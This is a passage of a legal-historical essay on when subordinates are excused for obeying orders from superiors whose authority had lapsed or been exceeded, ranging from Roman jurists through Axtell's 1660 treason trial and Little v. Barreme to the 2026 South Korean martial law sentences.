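Alfenus Varus became consul in 39 BC, when Antony, Octavian and Lepidus ruled Rome. His surviving text on obedience is about slaves, though he must have known many people who had obeyed the wrong general.

Nobody could sue a slave, so the victim of a slave's wrong sued the master. Tellegen-Couperus explains that a master who had known nothing about the wrong could pay or hand over the slave. A master who had ordered it was liable as if he had done it himself, and had to pay. If the slave later became free, the victim could sue him in person, and he would naturally reply that his master had ordered it.

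Alfenus accepts that reply for some acts and rejects it for others (44.7.20). Jurewicz prints the Latin, which runs roughly as follows:

- A slave does not always obey his master without penalty, for example if the master orders him to kill a man or to steal.
- So if he turned pirate on his master's orders, the court should allow a claim against him once he is free. The same goes for anything else he did by force, if the force was wrongful.
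- But if a brawl grew out of a lawsuit or a quarrel, or he used force to hold on to a right, and there was no serious crime in it, the praetor should not allow the claim.

A master's right to command his slave was about as complete as any in Rome, but it did not cover murder. Javolenus puts no such limit on his own rule, which, taken literally, excuses a free man for anything he does in obeying a genuine superior. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, whom Jurewicz quotes, offers one way to reconcile the two rules. He thought a master's order carried less authority than a magistrate's, because the slave was also subject to the state's laws and his master could not release him from them.

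Scholars have argued for more than a century about whether Alfenus wrote this passage. Bremer and Perozzi thought that Justinian's compilers had composed all of it. Others would delete only the mention of theft. De Sarlo attributed the division between serious and minor wrongs to an eastern law school of the fourth or fifth century AD. On that view, Alfenus wrote little more than the case of a slave who deliberately kills another slave. Albanese, Benöhr, Watson and Roth all accept the text, and Roth recognises in it Alfenus's habit of multiplying variations on a case. Andreas Wacke first dismissed the text as a moralising note but later changed his mind.

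Jurewicz thinks that someone shortened the text. This is quite likely, since Alfenus's book reached the compilers only in later abridgements. In her view, Alfenus was answering only whether a freed slave owed Aquilian damages for something he had done under orders. She is therefore wary of scholars who derive from the text a general rule that slaves acting under orders answered for grave crimes but never for minor wrongs. One of them is Harke, whose survey of Roman liability for slaves appeared in a 2016 volume on intelligent agents and the law.

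The basic principle is probably old, even if the compilers changed its wording. Jurewicz finds it confirmed in a practice speech attributed to the rhetorician Quintilian, which the compilers never edited. The exact list of crimes is less certain.

Two short maxims near the end of the Digest make similar points. Ulpian would pardon an offence that is not "atrocious" if the offender was a slave obeying his master or someone in a master's place, such as a guardian (50.17.157). Paul says that whoever orders a wrong commits it, and that a person who is compelled to obey is not to blame (50.17.169). "Wrong" is Scott's loose translation of *damnum*, which means damage, so Paul may well have had Aquilian claims in mind.

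Ulpian and Alfenus both consider how serious the act was, but they may disagree about ordinary theft, which is on Alfenus's list but hardly seems atrocious. Paul ignores seriousness and asks whether the subordinate had to obey. If he meant a legal duty to obey, he and Javolenus largely agree. If he meant any real compulsion, his maxim, unlike Javolenus's, would also excuse a man whom an impostor forced to act at swordpoint. It is hard to tell which he meant because the compilers took these maxims out of their original context. Javolenus warned that any definition in the civil law may fail because of a slight discrepancy (50.17.202).

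### Acts that stood although the authority was missing

Elsewhere the jurists were much kinder to people who had relied on authority that was not there.

Roman jurists had detailed rules about when a governor's power ended. The prefect of Egypt kept his until his successor entered Alexandria, even if the successor was already in the province. Ulpian tells proconsuls, who governed some of the other provinces, to keep working until the new man arrives, because the province always needs someone through whom people can do their business (1.16.10). News travelled slowly, so a governor at one end of a province might go on hearing cases for days after his successor had landed at the other. According to the jurist Celsus, if a governor freed a slave or appointed a guardian before he knew his successor had arrived, the act is valid (1.18.17). Celsus does not discuss a governor who had heard the news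 and kept quiet.

In the same title of Justinian's collection, Paul writes that a governor has authority only while he stays in his province, and becomes a private person if he leaves it (1.18.3). This sentence could easily have contributed to the popular account of the Rubicon. But Paul lived about 250 years after Caesar, and he was discussing authority over the province's inhabitants. He doesn't mention soldiers or any punishment for the governor.

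One case concerns a runaway slave, called Barbarius Philippus in most editions, who hid his status, won the praetorship and gave judgments in Rome (1.14.3). Ulpian thinks his decisions were not void, for two reasons. The first is the welfare of the people who had brought their cases to him. The second is that the Roman people had the power to give a slave this office, and would have freed him if they had known. This second reason resembles apparent authority, since the litigants believed in his authority because of something the people, as principal, had done.

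Ulpian doesn't mention the officers who enforced these judgments. An officer who had seized a debtor's furniture on Barbarius's orders could presumably have cited a valid judgment, which would have left him much better off than the man who obeyed an impostor under Javolenus's rule.

Medieval lawyers wrote at length about this extract. In the fourteenth century Baldus de Ubaldis used it to explore the difference between an office and the person who occupies it. Courts in England and the United States later developed the de facto officer doctrine. When someone openly does the work of a public office under an appointment that looks genuine, his acts bind the public even if the appointment turns out to be defective. The doctrine protects the people who dealt with him, but it gives him no right to the office and does not apply to an intruder whom nobody had reason to take for an official.

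Private law made similar allowances. Gaius, who wrote a textbook in the second century AD, discusses mandate, in which one person (the agent) agrees to do something for another (the principal) without pay. The principal's death ends the mandate, but an agent who carries out the task without knowing of the death can still claim under it, for example for what he spent (3.160). In the English version on The Latin Library, a website of Latin texts, the claim is against the agent. That must be a slip, because the Latin, *posse me agere*, means that the agent can sue, and the reason Gaius gives is that an innocent mistake would otherwise cost the agent money.

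Gaius is far less generous to agents who exceed their authority. An agent told to buy land for 100,000 sesterces who pays 150,000 cannot claim anything from his principal, even if he offers to hand over the land for 100,000 (3.161). The difference makes sense if the agent's knowledge is what matters, since he can be expected to know his spending limit but not that his principal died last week in another province.

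Gaius then adds a case about a steward, a slave who managed his master's affairs. The master frees him, and a debtor who has not heard about it pays him as usual. Strictly speaking, the debtor has paid the wrong person, but most jurists held that he owed nothing more.

### A steward's order on the day after his dismissal

Suppose a landowner, Titius, dismisses his steward on Monday and tells nobody else. On Tuesday the steward orders a hired labourer, a free man who has worked under him for years, to pull down a wall on the edge of the estate. The wall belongs to a neighbour, Seius, and is worth 2,000 sesterces. Assume that until Monday the steward had the right to give such orders. (On a narrow reading of Javolenus he never had it over a hired man, and the labourer would have been liable on Sunday too.)

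| Text | What it depends on | Result for the labourer |
|---|---|---|
| Digest 9.2.37 | Whether the steward had the right to command | Seius sues him for 2,000. |
| Digest 44.7.20 | How serious the act was, and whether it came out of a dispute | Seius has no claim if the wall came down in a quarrel over the boundary. |
| Digest 50.17.157 | How serious the act was, and whom he obeyed | He is pardoned if a steward stands in a master's place. |
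| Digest 50.17.169 | Whether he had to obey | He gets no protection, since he could have refused and looked for other work. |
| Digest 1.18.17 | Whether the person giving the order knew that his authority had ended | He gets no protection, because the steward knew. |
| Digest 1.14.3 | Whether the principal put the person forward and others relied on him | The order stands. |
| Gaius 3.160 | Whether the person acting knew that the authority had ended | He can claim his costs from Titius. |

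Only Digest 9.2.37 clearly covers a free man who damages property on orders. The other texts apply by analogy, and some of the analogies are weak. Barbarius, for instance, held a public office, and Gaius's agent was unpaid.

The clearest conflict is in how the labourer and Gaius's debtor are treated. A tenant might pay the steward 2,000 sesterces in rent on the same Tuesday. Both the tenant and the labourer trusted the steward, and neither knew that his authority had ended on Monday. By the reasoning in Gaius, the tenant's debt is gone, but under Javolenus's rule the labourer is liable for what he did on the steward's order.

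This is partly because the damage falls on a stranger. If a tenant pays the dismissed steward, the loss falls on Titius, who chose the steward and could have told the tenants about the dismissal, whereas demolishing the wall harms Seius, who had no say in any of it. Titius's failure to announce the dismissal is a poor reason to deny Seius compensation for his wall. The people who lost cases in Barbarius's court were also outsiders in a sense, but they would presumably have lost before a genuine praetor too.

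This explains why somebody has to pay Seius, but not why it should be the labourer. If the order had come on Sunday, Javolenus would have let Seius sue the steward. By Tuesday the steward is more to blame, since he knows he has no authority, yet under the rule Seius must now sue the labourer instead. Perhaps Javolenus thought that an order from someone with no right to command had no force, so a man who acted on it was acting for himself. Paul's maxim that whoever orders damage causes it would at least keep the steward liable. Seius could then sue either of them, which would help him if the labourer had no money.

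The explanation also fails if the wall belongs to Titius. No third party has lost anything, and Titius could have prevented the damage by sending a message on Monday evening. The labourer's position now seems the same as the tenant's, but the wording of 9.2.37 makes no exception for him. His best defence would be that he was not at fault.

If the labourer does have to pay Seius, Gaius suggests how he might recover the money from Titius, since an agent who doesn't know that his authority has ended can still claim from his principal. But Gaius also says that instructions to steal from someone or injure him create no obligation (3.157). The labourer's claim would probably depend on whether he honestly believed that Titius had the right to pull down the wall.

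## Followers of a ruler without title: the Treason Act of 1495 and Axtell's trial in 1660

The labourer on Titius's estate could have asked at the house whether the steward still worked there, but a soldier in a war over the crown has nobody to ask, because the two sides disagree about who the principal is. English law has treated such people in opposite ways. In 1495 Parliament promised that nobody would be punished for fighting for the king of the day, whatever his right to the throne. In 1660 judges condemned Axtell, an army officer who had obeyed the men in control of the country in 1649.

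### Bosworth and the Act of 1495

From 1455, two branches of the royal family, Lancaster and York, fought over the English throne, which changed hands by force several times in thirty years. The winners could execute captured opponents after a summary trial under the law of arms, but that did not give them the dead men's land. To get it, they had Parliament pass acts of attainder, which declared named people traitors and confiscated their property.

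In August 1485 Henry Tudor's army killed Richard III at Bosworth, and Henry took the crown as Henry VII. Richard had been king for two years, so the men who fought for him were defending their king against an invader. Henry dated his own reign from the day before the battle so that they could be convicted of treason against him. Hanbury (1962), in *Legislation of Richard III*, calls this conviction "by fiction". In effect Henry had ended Richard's authority retrospectively, and no soldier at Bosworth could have discovered that it had ended. A chronicler at Crowland Abbey asked how kings could now be sure that their subjects would not desert them on the day of battle.

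Ten years later Parliament passed *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*, usually known as the Treason Act 1495. In modern English it runs roughly as follows:

- Subjects have a duty to serve the king "for the time being" in his wars, against every rebellion.
- It is against reason and good conscience that they should lose anything for doing this duty, whatever happens in the battle.
- From now on, nobody who serves the king in person, or elsewhere on his orders, can be convicted of treason or any other offence for that service, either in court or by act of Parliament.
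- Any later act or legal process to the contrary is void.
- Nobody who afterwards abandons his allegiance can benefit.

The Act applies whether or not the king has a good title. The historian G. R. Elton points out that it does not use the terms *de facto* (king in fact) and *de jure* (king by right). Earlier acts had carefully described beaten kings as kings in deed but not of right. Francis Bacon, who wrote a history of Henry's reign in the 1620s, explained the Act by saying that subjects should not have to inquire into the king's title. Elton thinks Bacon made too much of this, but the point is fair. Henry's own claim came through his mother from a family that had begun out of wedlock, and an ordinary soldier could not be expected to judge whether that claim was good.

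The Act applied only to future cases, so it did not help Richard's men. It protected Henry's own soldiers at a time when he needed them. That July Perkin Warbeck, who claimed to be a son of Edward IV, had tried to land troops in Kent. If Warbeck had won, Henry's men could have cited the Act in their defence. It might not have helped them much, because one Parliament cannot bind the next and Warbeck could have had the Act repealed. It is still on the statute book in England and Wales.

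### Axtell in Westminster Hall

The English Civil War between Charles I and Parliament began in 1642. By late 1648 Parliament had won, and both its Houses wanted to make peace with the king. The army did not, and in December soldiers kept most members of the Commons out of the chamber. By the judges' later count, 46 members remained, about an eighth of the House, and 26 of them voted to set up a court to try Charles. The House of Lords refused to agree, so the remaining members of the Commons went ahead without it. The court condemned Charles, and he was executed on 30 January 1649.

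Daniel Axtell, a lieutenant colonel, had commanded soldiers in Westminster Hall during the king's trial. After the monarchy returned in 1660, he stood trial on 15 October for "compassing and imagining" the king's death, which was treason under a statute of 1351. Garcia Nannig, Rossi Valenzuela and Vera Valdes (2018), in *Selecciones del Juicio y Ejecución del Coronel Daniel Axtell*, reproduce a long extract from the account of the trial published in 1660.

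The prosecution objected to what Axtell had done in the hall, not to his having been an officer or even to his having brought the soldiers there. Witnesses swore that he beat four or five soldiers with his cane until they shouted "Justice!", and that on the last day he had them shout "Execution!" When a masked woman in the gallery called out that Oliver Cromwell was a traitor, he told his men to shoot. She was Lady Fairfax, the wife of the general whose orders Axtell said he was following. Another witness, Samuel Burden, said Axtell had sent soldiers to fetch the hangman.

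Axtell denied most of this. He suggested that if he had hit anyone, it was for shouting, and that bystanders had misheard him telling the men "I will Justice you." He added that silencing a lady was not treason.

His legal defence was more serious. Parliament had commissioned the general, Lord Fairfax, and Axtell held a commission under Fairfax dating from March 1648, when both Houses were still sitting. He argued that if he had disobeyed, he would have died by the law of war. Citing Parliament's own published interpretation of the 1495 Act, he argued that even if the authority above him had existed only "in Fact and not Right", those who acted under it should be safe. If serving Parliament was treason, he said, General Monck, who had just brought the king back, was as guilty as he was, and nobody in England would be left to sit on a jury.

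### The judges' answers

The judges and prosecutors gave Axtell several answers, which correspond to different defects in an order. They said he had exceeded his authority, since his commission made him an officer but did not cover shouting for the king's death or looking for witnesses against the king. They also made an argument close to lapsed authority, that he could not rely on the Parliament that granted his commission because he and his colleagues in the army had broken it up. The presiding judge, the Lord Chief Baron, also held that no person or assembly had ever had power to put a king on trial. On that view, Fairfax could not have authorised it either.

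Sir John Kelyng, a lawyer for the Crown who later became chief justice, briefly summarized this in his law reports. Axtell had pleaded that he had to obey his superior or die. This was no excuse, because the superior was a traitor and obedience to a traitorous command "is also traitorous".

Kelyng's version sounds like strict liability, but the Lord Chief Baron relied heavily on what Axtell knew. He told Axtell, an officer who had watched the army purge Parliament, that he "could not but notoriously know" what it had done. He also said that a man must take notice whether the authority over him is good or not, which would make even a soldier who had never heard of the purge liable. On this evidence Axtell was hardly an innocent follower, so we can learn little from his case about how the judges would have treated one.

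The Lord Chief Baron also asked how Axtell knew that his orders came from Fairfax. Axtell replied that Cromwell and Cromwell's son-in-law Ireton had passed the orders on and told him they were Fairfax's. Few lieutenant colonels would have asked Cromwell for proof, but an agent's own word about his authority is weak evidence in commercial law too.

The court held that a soldier given an unjust order owed "passive not active Obedience", meaning that he should refuse to carry it out and accept the punishment. This is a lot to ask if the punishment is death, but the evidence that soldiers faced death for refusing was poor. *The Trial and Condemnation of Col. Daniel Axtell*, a pamphlet of 1660, reports that the court pointed to Colonel Huncks, who had refused to sign the order to the executioner and had come to no harm. Huncks was a prosecution witness with a pardon, however, and Axtell accused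 him of testifying to save himself. William Hewlet, whom the Crown accused of being the masked executioner, claimed that his colonel had locked him up with nine others for refusing to go on the scaffold, but soldiers from the regiment testified that they had all refused and that nobody had gone to prison.

So Axtell may well have had a real choice. English judges later accepted fear as a defence for joining rebels, but a narrow one. In 1746 they tried a Jacobite officer called MacGrowther, who said his lord had threatened to burn his house. They held that only a present fear of death excused joining rebels, and only while the fear lasted.

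The jury convicted Axtell without leaving the room. According to Executed Today (2014), he and Francis Hacker died on 19 October. Hacker had commanded the guard that brought the king into court and had signed the order that Huncks refused to sign.

### Vane and the power in possession

The 1495 Act did not fit Axtell's case, because it protected those who served the king, and in January 1649 the king was on trial. After his execution England had no king for eleven years, and a defence based on the Act became much stronger. Sir Henry Vane raised that defence in June 1662.

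Vane was a leading politician of the republic who had taken no part in the king's trial. The Crown prosecuted him for helping to govern and defend the country while Charles II was abroad. *The Tryal of Sir Henry Vane Kt* (1662) prints his defence, including a speech that the court would not let him finish. He argued that no king had been in possession of the crown, and that he had lived under "Powers regnant", which stood in the position of a king in fact. He had some good legal authority for this, since Sir Edward Coke, the most influential legal writer of the century, had read the treason statute of 1351 as protecting only a king in possession. Honoré (1967), in *Allegiance and The Usurper*, lists later writers who repeated Coke's reading, including Hale, Hawkins, Foster and East. If they were right, nobody could commit treason against a king in exile.

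The judges replied in 1662 that Charles II had been king in fact as well as by right from the moment his father died, and that traitors had merely kept him from using his power. Henry VII had done something similar when he backdated his reign. The ruling put people who had lived through the 1650s in an impossible position, because saying the same thing at the time would have risked their lives. The National Archives' *Treason doth never prosper; what’s the reason?* explains that the republic had made it treason to declare Charles the rightful king. Christopher Love stood trial in 1651 on charges that included this.

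Vane's conviction is therefore hard to reconcile with the Act's purpose, although the judges could point to its wording, which mentions only a king. A clerk in the republic's navy office was no better able to judge whether his government was lawful than an archer at Bosworth. But Vane's case is a poor test of how the Act should apply to such followers, because he had given orders as well as followed them.

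Later lawyers found Vane's case awkward. East suggested that Vane was guilty because he had actively kept Charles from returning. Honoré objects that this is irrelevant if nobody owes allegiance to a king who is out of possession. The eighteenth-century judge Sir Michael Foster followed Coke's rule that allegiance belongs to the king in possession. William Blackstone, from whose *Commentaries* generations of students learned law, was more cautious. He thought the law excused people who obeyed a king in fact, but did not command them to fight against the rightful king in exile. That would protect the navy clerk without requiring him to join the republic's army, and it seems the better rule for subordinates.

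The two accounts of Axtell's trial also differ on whether his plea would have been good against a charge of making war on the king. In the pamphlet, the court tells him it would have been. In the fuller account, a prosecutor says only that he might have raised it and that the Crown would have answered. Vane's conviction makes the fuller account more believable.

### Who was left out of the pardon

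Applied consistently, the judges' reasoning would have made traitors of the soldiers who shouted when Axtell hit them, but Parliament had already prevented that with the *Indemnity and Oblivion Act 1660*. Under the Act, the king pardoned treason and other crimes that people had committed since the late 1630s on the orders, or supposed orders, of either side, including those of the republic and of Cromwell as Lord Protector. The Act excluded some people, mostly by name.

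| Left out of the full pardon | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| People involved in the king's death | 49 named, plus two masked men on the scaffold | Trial for treason |
| Those among the 49 who had given themselves up | 19 | No execution without a further act of Parliament |
| Vane and General John Lambert | 2 | No pardon |
| Men who sat in the king's court, and Sir Arthur Haselrig | 7 | Penalties short of death |
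| John Hutchinson and Francis Lascelles | 2 | A ban from office, and for Lascelles a fine of a year's income |
| Other politicians, officers and clergy | 18 | Loss of the pardon if they took public office |
| Dead men, including Cromwell | 24 | Penalties against their estates |

Forty-two of the 49 had been members of the court that tried the king. The other seven were the court's prosecutor, a clerk, its serjeant-at-arms, a preacher, Hewlet, Hacker and Axtell. Ten of the 49 were executed in October 1660, and three more in 1662 after their capture abroad. Vane's execution in June 1662 brought the total to fourteen. Only Axtell and Hacker were executed for what they had done in command of the guards.

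The army had tens of thousands of men, but no ordinary soldier was on the list apart from the supposed executioners. Burden had belonged to Axtell's company, which was drawn up in the Banqueting House for the execution, and he testified for the Crown. The Act also let soldiers keep their wages, by protecting anyone who had received military pay before 25 March 1659 from having to account for it.

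The pardon barred claims for compensation as well as punishment. A landowner could no longer sue the soldiers who had taken his horses during the wars. A collector who had seized goods on the orders of any of these governments could not be sued for what he had handed over to the public treasury, "and noe more", so the victim could still sue him for anything he had kept. This was a sensible way to treat subordinates, but it left innocent owners to bear the rest of the loss.

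### What each rule encourages

The 1495 Act gives a soldier less reason to desert a king who looks likely to lose, which answers the Crowland chronicler's worry. It should also make defeat less dangerous, since the losing king's men can go home and the new king doesn't have to hunt them down. But it also helps anyone who seizes the crown and keeps it. Honoré cites one editor of Bacon's history who read the Act as an advance pardon for successful rebels. A rebel could tell his recruits that the law would protect them as soon as he was crowned.

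The rule in Axtell's case, by contrast, gives people a reason to refuse an order when refusal might still do some good. Cromwell needed somebody to sign the order to the executioner, and after Huncks refused, Cromwell turned to Hacker. But the threat of punishment works only if people believe the old government might return, and few would have expected that in January 1649. Once people have obeyed, the same threat gives them a strong reason to prevent its return. If the rule had been applied to everyone who had served the republic, the whole army would have had a reason to fight Charles II in 1660.

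Before Charles II returned, he promised a pardon to anyone who claimed it by a deadline, as the Roman Senate had done for the armies of declared enemies, though he let Parliament name exceptions. The Act of 1660 then protected most of the republic's servants, as the 1495 Act would have done if their ruler had been a king. Only a few dozen people closely connected with the execution of Charles I were left to the judges' harsher rule. This was probably better than applying either rule to everyone, but it depended on Parliament choosing the exceptions fairly.

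Axtell had reason to doubt that it did. He claimed the pardon in time and had a certificate showing this. By his own account, the Commons first voted to spare his life, and he was walking about London openly when a man who had promised to help him had him arrested. His name then appeared on the capital list. The court accepted the certificate but told him it made no difference.

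## Officers who obeyed orders beyond their superior's power: Little v. Barreme and South Korea's martial law

The judges who condemned Axtell thought nobody could ever have authorised the trial of a king. Captain George Little of the US Navy got into trouble for obeying a much more ordinary order. In 1799 he seized a merchant ship on the government's instructions, and the courts later decided that the president could order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports but not of ships returning from them.

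### The seizure of the Flying Fish

The United States was then fighting an undeclared naval war with France, and Congress had banned American ships from trading with French territory. An act of February 1799 let the president instruct navy captains to stop any American ship they suspected of breaking the ban, and to seize the ship if it was sailing to a French port.

This left a loophole, because a merchant could claim to be heading for a neutral island, slip into a French port and then sail home safely. The secretary of the navy, acting for President John Adams, therefore sent his captains a copy of the act with a broader instruction to look out for American ships using Danish or other foreign papers as cover and "bound to or from French ports".

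On 2 December 1799 Little's frigate, the Boston, captured the Flying Fish on its way from Jérémie, in the French colony that is now Haiti, to St Thomas, a Danish island. Little took it for an American ship in disguise, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Little et al. v. Barreme et al.*, it was Danish and carried Danish and neutral property. A court in Massachusetts gave the ship and cargo back but refused damages. On appeal the owners won about $8,500, several years' pay for a navy captain, and Little took the case to the Supreme Court.

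Chief Justice John Marshall delivered the opinion on 27 February 1804. Little had mistaken the ship's nationality, but he had some grounds for suspicion, and a reasonable mistake of that kind might have excused him. Marshall did not have to decide whether it did, because the navy could not lawfully have seized even an American ship on that voyage. The case therefore depended on whether Little's orders protected him.

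Marshall admitted that the "first bias of my mind" was to say that the orders could not make the seizure legal but might still save the officer from paying damages for it. Military men have to obey in a way that civil officials do not, he had thought, and no navy could work otherwise. The owners could take their claim to the government that had issued the orders, and the two countries could negotiate. But his colleagues disagreed, and he gave way. The instructions, he wrote, could not "legalize an act which without those instructions would have been a plain trespass".

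The sentence about trespass is a weak answer to Marshall's own first view. He had thought that the orders might excuse Little even though they didn't make the seizure legal, and the sentence doesn't explain why they shouldn't. A better argument for holding Little liable is that the owners had nobody else to sue. They could not sue the United States without its consent, so excusing Little would have left them to rely on diplomats for compensation.

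Congress eventually relieved Little of the loss. An act passed on 17 January 1807, printed in *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*, required the Treasury's accounting officers to settle the "damages, interest and charges" in the Flying Fish case and to pay whatever was necessary out of public money.

The outcome was sensible, since the owners had someone they could sue and the government paid for its own mistake. But Little had no right to be reimbursed. He needed a special act of Congress, which passed almost three years after he lost his case and more than seven years after the seizure. If Congress had been short of money, or had disliked him, he could have been ruined for following his instructions. On the question of whom to sue, Marshall gave much the same answer as the Roman jurist Javolenus.

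### When criminal law excuses obedience

Little's case was about money. A criminal court has to decide whether the subordinate deserves punishment, and modern law is usually much kinder to him. It commonly excuses him unless he knew that the order was unlawful or the order was manifestly unlawful. Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, compares several versions of this rule from the point of view of an Italian military prosecutor. Together with the Australian statute that Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, quotes, they run as follows:

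- In a US court-martial, acting under orders is a defence unless the accused knew that they were unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. (Sergio takes the wording from the manual for military commissions, which try foreign detainees, but Rule 916(d) of the court-martial manual is the same.)
- Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, starts from the opposite end. Orders are no excuse unless the accused had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. He needs all three. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.
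- Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 excuses a person who obeyed an unlawful order if he did not know, "and could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful.
- In Italy a soldier must refuse an order that is manifestly a crime, or manifestly directed against the institutions of the state, and must report it. If he thinks an order breaks the rules in some less obvious way, he has to say so to the person who gave it. If that person confirms the order, he must carry it out.

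The differences matter most for orders that look fine at first. Imagine a lieutenant whose captain tells him to search a farmhouse and take away a radio. Nothing about this looks criminal, but a regulation forbids it, and the lieutenant has the regulations in his bag and an hour to spare. An Australian court could hold that he should have looked. An American court would ask what a person of ordinary sense would have known, which probably does not include the regulation. In Italy he is safe if he noticed the problem, raised it and got a confirmation. He may also be safe if he honestly noticed nothing, though Sergio reports that some Italian writers want soldiers to refuse every criminal order, however well hidden the crime. (Article 33 would not come up, because stealing one radio is very unlikely to reach The Hague.)

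Australian law comes closest to a duty of inquiry. Walker-Munro says that service members may presume an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and comes from a superior acting within his professional competence, but that they must seek clarification if the order is ambiguous. How much a court can expect of them depends on their rank and experience and on whether there was an emergency.

On Sergio's account, an order is "manifestly" criminal if the average person would immediately recognise it as a crime, such as an order to shoot a peaceful passer-by. What the particular soldier noticed does not matter. An early draft of the Italian military code would have denied the defence only to a soldier who realised that he was committing a crime, but the drafters chose an objective test because almost anyone could claim not to have realised.

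The judge at the court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley explained the same thing to the jury. Calley's platoon had massacred the villagers of My Lai, in Vietnam, in March 1968, and he said his captain had ordered it. The jury had to consider whether Calley knew such an order was unlawful and, if it was not sure, whether a man of ordinary sense would have known. The jury convicted him of murder.

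### Wrong in content, or wrong because of who gave it

The manifest-illegality test was designed for orders like the one Calley described, which are wrong because of what they command. Such an order would be just as wrong if a president gave it and every court in the country authorised it. A subordinate can see the problem by looking at what he is about to do.

A superior may have the legal power to give such an order. East German law permitted border guards to shoot people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall. After reunification, German courts still rejected the guards' defence of superior orders, because shooting people for leaving so plainly violated the basic prohibition on killing.

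Little's instruction, by contrast, was to do ordinary naval work by stopping a suspected smuggler and taking it into port. If Congress had written "to or from" in the act, he could lawfully have seized an American ship on the same voyage, and he and his crew would have done exactly the same things. The order was wrong only because the person giving it lacked the power, so Little could not have found the defect by thinking about the seizure itself.

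He could have found it by reading the statute, and he had a copy. Few subordinates are as well placed, and a sailor in the boarding party certainly wasn't. But Little was not a lawyer, and the secretary of the navy had read the same act more broadly. Marshall thought the broader reading would have made the trade ban more effective. He also thought the president might have been able to order such seizures without any statute, but that Congress, by authorising some seizures, had implicitly excluded the rest. That is a good legal argument, but it's a lot to expect a captain to work out during a chase. If Little had faced a criminal charge under any of the modern rules, he would very probably have gone free.

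Courts also tend to treat mistakes of fact more leniently than mistakes of law, a distinction that is awkward to apply when a superior lacked the power to give an order. Italy's general criminal code, for example, excuses someone who believed an order to be lawful "due to a mistake of fact". A soldier who has not heard that his colonel lost his command yesterday has made a mistake of fact. If he knows his colonel's position but wrongly thinks colonels can order house searches, he has made a mistake of law, though the two mistakes probably feel the same to him.

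### The night of 3 December 2024 in Seoul

Both kinds of defect arose in South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared emergency martial law late on 3 December 2024. Troops went to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission. Assembly members got past the soldiers and police and voted to repeal the decree, and the cabinet lifted it within hours.

Yoon was the serving president and commander-in-chief when he declared martial law, so he exceeded his authority rather than acting after it had ended. The Assembly suspended his powers eleven days later. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet has deliberated. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. It found that the decree lacked legal grounds and that Yoon had not followed the required procedures, according to *South Korea's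 Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026).

A soldier could perhaps have judged that there was no war on, but he had no way to judge whether Yoon had followed the required procedure. Yoon had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he went on television, and several of them testified that he simply told them what he had decided. He called nine others too late or not at all. Checking the paperwork afterwards could have misled the soldier, because Yoon falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse and later destroyed it. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this, for violating the ministers' right to deliberate, and for using presidential guards to resist arrest.

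The main case against Yoon is still open. A Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. The appeal court is due to rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

The courts have disagreed most about Han Duck-soo, the prime minister. He was sentenced to 23 years in prison in January 2026, reduced to 15 on appeal in May. On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned the appeal judgment by nine votes to three and sent the case back. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) describes how the court distinguished what Han did before the declaration of martial law from what he did after it.

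Beforehand, Han had suggested a cabinet meeting and helped to summon the ministers. The appeal court saw this as an attempt to make an illegal decree look legitimate. But the constitution requires a cabinet meeting, and a prime minister who hoped his colleagues would talk the president out of issuing the decree would also have suggested one. According to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had not proved what Han intended, or that he knew of the plan in advance. Han had testified that he tried to dissuade Yoon.

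After the declaration, however, Han pressed ministers to sign the decree, and discussed blockading the Assembly and cutting off water and electricity to media outlets. The court treated this as taking part in the insurrection, and by then he could not claim that he didn't know what he was helping with.

### The five commanders

On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five senior officers for their part in the insurrection. The prison terms below come from The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), and most of the court's reasons come from a Korean news report, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026).

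| Officer | Post | Years sought | Sentence | What the court weighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defense Counterintelligence Command | 30 | 18 years | He discussed the plan with Yoon and the defence minister in advance, and his notes covered the arrest of 14 prominent people. |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense Command | 30 | 15 years | He passed on an order to drag lawmakers out, but told his men to go unarmed. |
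| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence Command | 20 | 12 years | He planned the arrest of election staff, though his command had no power to investigate in peacetime. |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 25 | 10 years | He issued a decree banning political activity. There was too little evidence that he had planned anything, and he forbade tasers and blank rounds. |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Army Special Warfare Command | 20 | 9 years | He took the leading role at the Assembly, but cooperated with investigators from the start. |

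All except Kwak denied meaning to subvert the constitution. The court did not believe them, and in most cases it had good evidence of what they knew. Yeo had been in the meetings, and Lee had written a note the day before about using a counter-terrorism unit to seal off the Assembly.

Moon's case is the most useful one for orders beyond a superior's power. The court inferred that he was well aware of the illegality because his own command had no authority to arrest or question civilians in peacetime. He did not need to know anything about cabinet procedure or the president's emergency powers. An officer can reasonably be expected to know what his own unit is for, even if not the limits of everyone above him. The Roman jurist Gaius seems to have thought similarly about agents who overspent.

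Park is the closest of the five to a plain subordinate. He became martial law commander that same night, and the court found it unproven that he had ordered the troops to the Assembly, but he was still sentenced to ten years. The decree he issued banned all political activity, and he asked the police chief to block access to the Assembly, the one body that could vote to end martial law. The flaw in Yoon's declaration was partly procedural and hidden, but a general could see what was wrong with these orders, and with the order to carry lawmakers out of the chamber, from their content.

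### Soldiers who delayed or refused

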